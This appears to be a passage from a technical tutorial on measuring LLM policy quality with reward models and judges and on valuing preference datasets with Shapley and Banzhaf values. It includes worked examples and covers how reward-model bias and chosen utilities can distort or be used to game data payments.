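In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's $J$ was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The shared correction used the same error rate for both models, then divided the resulting mistake by a small number, which magnified it. Its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong ranking.

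Fiedler recommends checking whether $J$ differs between the compared models, but this check has limits. In the mathematics results, the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant for either judge, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that seemed significant.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the biology ranking right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. With judges this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, so the labeled questions probably happened to favor Gemma more than the test questions did. Using separate labels removes the bias from sharing labels across models, but a small sample can still be unrepresentative by chance.

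Each candidate needs its own labels, so comparing many candidates is expensive. With 200 labels for each of 20 checkpoints, people would have to rate 4,000 answers. A developer can instead use the reward model to pick two or three checkpoints and have people label only those. This works if the best checkpoint is among them, so it is sensible to include one or two that scored well with a different judge.

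### Disagreement among annotators

Noise in the human labels limits how much a reward model can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose people choose between two answers and each policy wins about half the time. If two annotators agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, even a perfect predictor of human opinion can explain only $2a - 1$ of the variance in one annotator's choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed on about 73% of pairs. At that rate, a reward model could reduce the number of labels needed by at most about 46%, however many unlabeled prompts the developer scored.

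Having several people judge the same answers reduces this noise, but with a fixed number of judgments it is usually better to label more prompts once each, for the same reason that new prompts are more useful than repeated responses to the same prompt. A small set of prompts with two labels each is still useful for estimating how often labelers agree.

More labels can't correct a bias that the annotators share. PPI gives an unbiased estimate only of the average judgment in the population the developer drew the annotators from. If they all overrate long answers, the corrected estimate will be too high for those answers, and its confidence interval won't reflect the error. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the oracle reflects what the people affected value, and treat the choice of oracle as a question of governance.

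The choice of labelers can decide the ranking. If experienced gardeners prefer B's advice on yellowing leaves while most users prefer A's friendlier answers, two careful studies could report opposite results, each correct for the group it sampled. The developer then has to decide whose judgment matters for the product. If the product is meant to help users keep their plants alive, gardeners seem the better choice.

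## Valuing training data by the reward of the model it produces

A developer can use a policy's average reward to estimate what its training data is worth. With one dataset, the estimate is how much the average reward rises after training on it. With several datasets, the contribution of each depends on which others the developer has already used, so the developer needs a rule for dividing the total increase among them.

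### Dividing the reward among sources

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ data sources, and let $\pi_S$ be the policy aligned on the sources in a subset $S$, which game theorists call a coalition. The coalition's utility is that policy's expected reward:

$$v(S) = J(\pi_S)$$

The utility of the empty coalition, $v(\varnothing)$, is the score of the starting model. The Shapley value of source $i$ is the average amount it adds to a coalition:

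$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Suppose the starting model scores 0, and training it on source A alone gives a score of 0.30, on B alone 0.20, and on both 0.40.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
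| B, then A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.40, the whole improvement, so a developer could pay A's owner 62.5% of a fixed budget and B's owner 37.5%. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the values sum to the total improvement, sources with identical effects get equal values, a source that never changes the score gets zero, and, when two utilities are added together, each source's value is the sum of its values under the two.

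Shapley values are a way to divide a payment and can be a poor guide to which data to buy. Suppose sources A and A′ are near-duplicates that each raise the score by 0.30 alone and still raise it by only 0.30 together, while source C always adds 0.10. The Shapley values are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. Buying the two highest-valued sources, A and A′, would raise the score by 0.30, while buying A and C would raise it by 0.40. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains more generally that many different utility functions have the same Shapley values, so the values alone aren't enough to determine how well a particular subset would do.

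### How reward errors pass into the values

Suppose the reward model overrates every policy trained on B by 0.15, perhaps because B's examples teach a format it scores too highly. The measured utilities become 0.30 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.55 for both. A still adds 0.30 alone or 0.20 on top of B, so its value stays at 0.25. B now adds 0.35 alone or 0.25 on top of A, so its value rises from 0.15 to 0.30, above A's. A's share of a fixed budget falls from 62.5% to about 45%, although its data hasn't changed.

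The general rule follows from the formula, which only adds and subtracts utilities with fixed weights. If the measured utility is the true utility plus an average error, $\hat v(S) = v^*(S) + b(S)$, then

$$\phi_i(\hat v) = \phi_i(v^*) + \phi_i(b)$$

A source's value is therefore wrong by the Shapley value of the error. The effect depends on which policies the error favors:

| Change to the scores | Value of A | Value of B |
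|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| +0.15 for every policy trained on B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| +0.15 only for the policy trained on both | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| +0.15 for every policy except the starting model | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| +0.15 for every policy and the starting model | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| All scores doubled | 0.50 | 0.30 |

When all the policies answer the same prompts, a prompt offset adds the same amount to every utility, so it cancels in each difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This works only if the developer measures the starting model's score and uses it as $v(\varnothing)$. Game theory usually sets $v(\varnothing)$ to zero, which, with an average offset of 5 points, would add 2.5 to the value of each of the two sources. Doubling the scores doubles the values but leaves their order and proportions unchanged. Standardizing the scores with one mean and one standard deviation also rescales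 the values without changing their order or proportions.

Subtracting one source's value from another's gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big]$$

The weights add up to 1, so the gap in value between sources $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average of ordinary policy comparisons. Each compares a policy trained with $i$ to one trained with $j$, with the same other sources in both. The two sources are ranked in the wrong order when the average differential bias in these comparisons favors the less valuable source and exceeds the true gap.

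Independent noise distorts Shapley values less. If each measured utility has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, a Shapley value has a standard deviation of $s$ with two sources but only about $0.24s$ with nine. With nine sources, about 84% of the variance comes from four policies: the starting model, the one trained on the source alone, the one trained on everything else, and the one trained on everything. Sampling extra responses from those four is the most efficient way to make the value more precise.

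Variation between training runs can still overwhelm small contributions. In *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), the sources were individual images and the utility was a classifier's accuracy. Repeating the valuation with five random seeds gave Shapley rankings with an average correlation of about 0.04. A whole dataset should change a model much more than one image, so its value should be easier to measure. Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, and prove that it tolerates the largest errors in utility before two clearly different sources swap ranks. However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total improvement, so they need rescaling before being used to split a payment.

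### Nine sources without 511 alignment runs

An exact Shapley value requires the utility of every coalition. Nine sources form $2^9 = 512$ coalitions. The empty one is the starting model, so the developer would need 511 alignment runs. *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann, 2025) proposed training one policy per source and calculating the rest. The first version, from December 2025, tested four sources, and the revised version, retitled *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, tested nine.

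The method assumes that the developer trains on the sources in turn, using each finished policy as the starting point and reference for the next stage. The losses of DPO and IPO depend only on how much training changes the relative probability of two responses. If training is perfect and the data determine a unique best change, a source causes the same change whatever policy it starts from. The changes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the order of the sources doesn't matter. The log probability of a complete response under the policy for coalition $S$ is then, up to a constant for each prompt,

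$$\hat s_S = \ell_0 + \sum_{i \in S}(\ell_i - \ell_0)$$

where $\ell_0$ is the response's log probability under the starting model and $\ell_i$ is its log probability under the policy trained on source $i$ alone. For example, suppose the starting model gives each of two responses a probability of 2%. Training on A alone changes these to 4% and 1%, and training on B alone changes them to 3% and 4%. A multiplies the two probabilities by 2 and 0.5, and B multiplies them by 1.5 and 2. Together they multiply the first by 3 and the second by 1, so a policy trained on both should be three times as likely to give the first response.

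Real training satisfies neither assumption. It stops early, and a finite dataset does not determine the probabilities of most responses, as happened with the DPO policies that shifted probability to responses nobody had evaluated. Tamine and colleagues therefore compared the calculated log probabilities with those of policies they trained in sequence. They used four small models, from the SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 families, and coalitions of three, six and nine sources, each in three orders.

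The measure was the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected responses in 512 held-out pairs. Repeating the same training with three random seeds showed how much this gap varies by chance. In every case, the average error of the calculation and the effect of changing the order were each at most twice that variation. Tests with DPO instead of IPO on the two smallest models gave similar results.

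This is good evidence that the shortcut doesn't fail badly, but the test compares log probabilities rather than Shapley values. An error twice the size of normal retraining variation could still change which response a policy ranks first. For three sources, checking the values directly would take only seven alignment runs. The shortcut also uses each single-source policy in half of all coalitions, so if one training run turns out well by chance, the gain is repeated in all of those coalitions and doesn't average out of the source's value.

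Most developers would also pool the data and train once, rather than train on the sources in sequence. If two sources contained identical data, perfect sequential training would apply the same change twice, while pooled training would apply it once. In a test on the smallest model, sequential and pooled training differed by 1.20 to 1.43 times the retraining variation. The resulting policies ranked the two responses differently in 1.3% of held-out pairs with three sources and 3.0% with nine. The values should therefore apply reasonably well to pooled training, at least for that model.

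### Choosing from a fixed list instead of generating

The formula for $\hat s_S$ scores a complete response but doesn't provide a practical way to write one. Generating text requires the probability of each next token, and calculating that from complete-response scores would mean summing over every possible continuation. Multiplying the single-source policies' next-token probabilities and rescaling them at each step generally gives a different distribution. In the first version, Tamine and colleagues merged the trained weights for each coalition and generated new responses to 128 prompts. The revised version avoids generation:

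1. Sample 16 responses to each held-out prompt from the starting model, each at most 64 tokens long.
2. For each coalition, select the response with the highest $\hat s_S$.
3. Score the selected response with a reward model, standardized over all the prompts and responses.
4. Average these scores over the prompts to get the coalition's utility.

Unlike the expected reward defined earlier, this utility depends only on which response a policy ranks first. A source that raises a good response's probability from 10% to 30% therefore adds nothing on that prompt if another response stays at 35%. The utility also ignores whether a source teaches the model to write something better than all 16 candidates. It may undervalue data that improve long answers, since 64 tokens is only about 50 words.

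The selection probably also favors short responses, because it uses total log probability. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token response has a log probability of about −14 and a 60-token response about −42. Part of a source's value may therefore come from making the policy more or less likely to choose a short answer.

The fixed list removes much of the sampling noise from comparisons between coalitions, because they all choose from the same responses. It also limits score inflation, because choosing among 16 samples, as in best-of-16, keeps the policy fairly close to the starting model. A policy that generates its own responses could move much further and find text that the reward model badly overrates. The resulting data values are therefore less affected by reward-model errors, but they measure how the data change a policy's choices among the starting model's answers, which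 may not match the data's effect on a deployed model.

### Where the three reward models agreed

All nine sources come from UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of about 64,000 prompts from six public collections. Each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 graded them all. Tamine and colleagues grouped the prompts by origin and paired the highest-graded response to each prompt with the lowest-graded one. Because the same judge graded every source, the values mostly compare collections of prompts and provide little information about the worth of different annotators.

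Three reward models scored the selected responses. They were GRM, UltraRM and the smallest model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. For Qwen2.5, the three gave the data sources broadly consistent values. Sources with a large positive value under one reward model tended to have positive values under the others, and most of the sources from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, had little value under all three. The clearest difference was that UltraRM separated ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, from the other seven sources.

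UltraRM is the least independent of the three judges because Cui and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback, along with other preference data. It learned from the same GPT-4 grades that determined the preferred responses in the nine sources. Its training data may also have included the prompts used for the valuation, since they came from the same dataset. Its different scores for the two conversation sources could reflect the sources' quality or its own training, and we can't tell which from the scores.

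Size may matter too. UltraFeedback took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT and 10,000 from UltraChat, and the valuation kept the sources' relative sizes. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, show how size enters the value when a developer pools data from many sources and the utility changes smoothly with the mix:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{m_i}{\bar m}\; c_i\; \frac{\log n}{n}$$

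Here $m_i$ is the size of source $i$, $\bar m$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how much the source differs from the typical mix in ways that affect the utility. A source that resembles the others has a $c_i$ near zero, so a low value doesn't mean its data are poor. When the utility is a reward-model score, $c_i$ also reflects any feature that the reward model scores too highly. Nine sources used in sequence don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem can only suggest why a large, unusual source might stand out.

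The choice of reward model had clearer effects in the first version of the study, which used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Evol-Instruct, a set of machine-written instructions, had a positive value for helpfulness but the most negative value of the four sources for harmlessness. UltraChat contributed mainly to harmlessness and had almost no value for helpfulness. Whether a buyer would pay for Evol-Instruct therefore depends on which of the two qualities they care about. A source's value also depends on the test prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models on single UltraFeedback prompt sources and found that each source gave the best results in at least one category.

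### Arbitrary and gameable values

Diehl and Wilson argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) that the formal conditions behind the Shapley value make the results look more objective than they are. The conditions apply only after someone has chosen a utility, and several utilities are usually defensible. Whoever computes the values could pick the utility that favors a particular contributor, and the other contributors would have little basis for objecting.

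One of their examples is an increasing transformation of the score, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged but can reverse the ranking of data. Suppose three data sources, A, B and C, have utilities $v(A) = 0.20$, $v(B) = 0.10$, $v(AC) = 0.60$ and $v(BC) = 0.66$. The difference in value between A and B is the average of $+0.10$ and $-0.06$, so A is worth 0.02 more than B. Squaring every utility keeps the models in the same order, but the two differences being averaged become $+0.030$ and $-0.076$, so B is now worth about 0.023 more than A.

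Diehl and Wilson measured such effects on five small datasets, treating each record as a separate contributor. They transformed the score, varied the relative penalties for different errors, and changed how they treated groups too small to train a useful model. On a credit dataset, changing how they treated these groups moved the median record's payment by about five times the average payment. Across all the datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of records moved into or out of the lowest tenth, which a developer might discard.

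Manipulation can also take little compute. A buyer who has already scored every coalition with two reward models can mix them in any proportion without training anything, because the values mix in the same proportion. Suppose the first gives A 0.25 and B 0.15, while the second has the bias towards B and gives them 0.25 and 0.30. If the second has weight $w$, B's value is $0.15 + 0.15w$, so any weight above two thirds puts B ahead. A buyer who wanted to pay A less could choose a weight of 0.7 and present the mixture as a balanced panel of reward models.

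The buyer could do the same with prompts, since a source's value is the average of its values on individual prompts. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) likewise argues that the design of the evaluation set can systematically distort data values and the prices based on them.

These objections are weaker for whole preference datasets in one respect: there is less need to invent utilities for groups too small to train on, because a developer can usually train a policy on a single dataset and the starting model has a real score. The objection about transforming the score still applies. Bradley–Terry gives differences in mean reward a definite meaning, but that doesn't establish that a point of reward is the right unit for a payment, and the win rate is a defensible alternative.

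A developer can also measure how much the choice of utility matters. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares Shapley rankings based on two common measures of a classifier, accuracy and the F1 score. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, agreement ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another. Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely than Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets and less closely on the other. The paper proposes calculating how far the weights on two utilities can shift before a given number of pairs of data points swap places in the ranking. This takes little extra computation once the values under each utility are available. If the order changes easily, the paper advises against relying on the values.

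The parties could prevent most manipulation by agreeing on the reward model, prompts, weights and treatment of the starting model before anyone sees the scores. Diehl and Wilson suggest similar safeguards, including recording how the valuer chose the utility and getting agreement from the people affected. A contract could also base each source's payment on the range of its values under several reward models chosen in advance. Even with these rules, every contributor could agree to a reward model that systematically overrates one source.

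Replacing the reward score with another utility avoids the reward model's errors but introduces others. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) values a record by placing it in a language model's prompt and measuring how much it raises the probability of a recorded answer to a similar question. On HelpSteer2, an LLM judge confirmed labeling contradictions in 18 of 70 pairs that the method flagged, compared with 4 of 70 in a control sample. The method is therefore useful for finding bad labels, but a high value means only that a record helps predict the other recorded answers, which may contain the same mistakes.

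Correcting a bias that the reward models share takes human ratings, but unusually few, because every coalition chooses from the same 16 responses. Rating all 16 for each of 200 prompts, or 3,200 responses in total, would give a human utility for all 512 coalitions on those prompts. Prediction-powered inference could then correct the reward-model values, using each source's value on a prompt in place of the gap between two policies. In the two-source example, the correction would remove the reward model's extra 0.15 for B, which people don't share, and A's owner would again get the larger payment.
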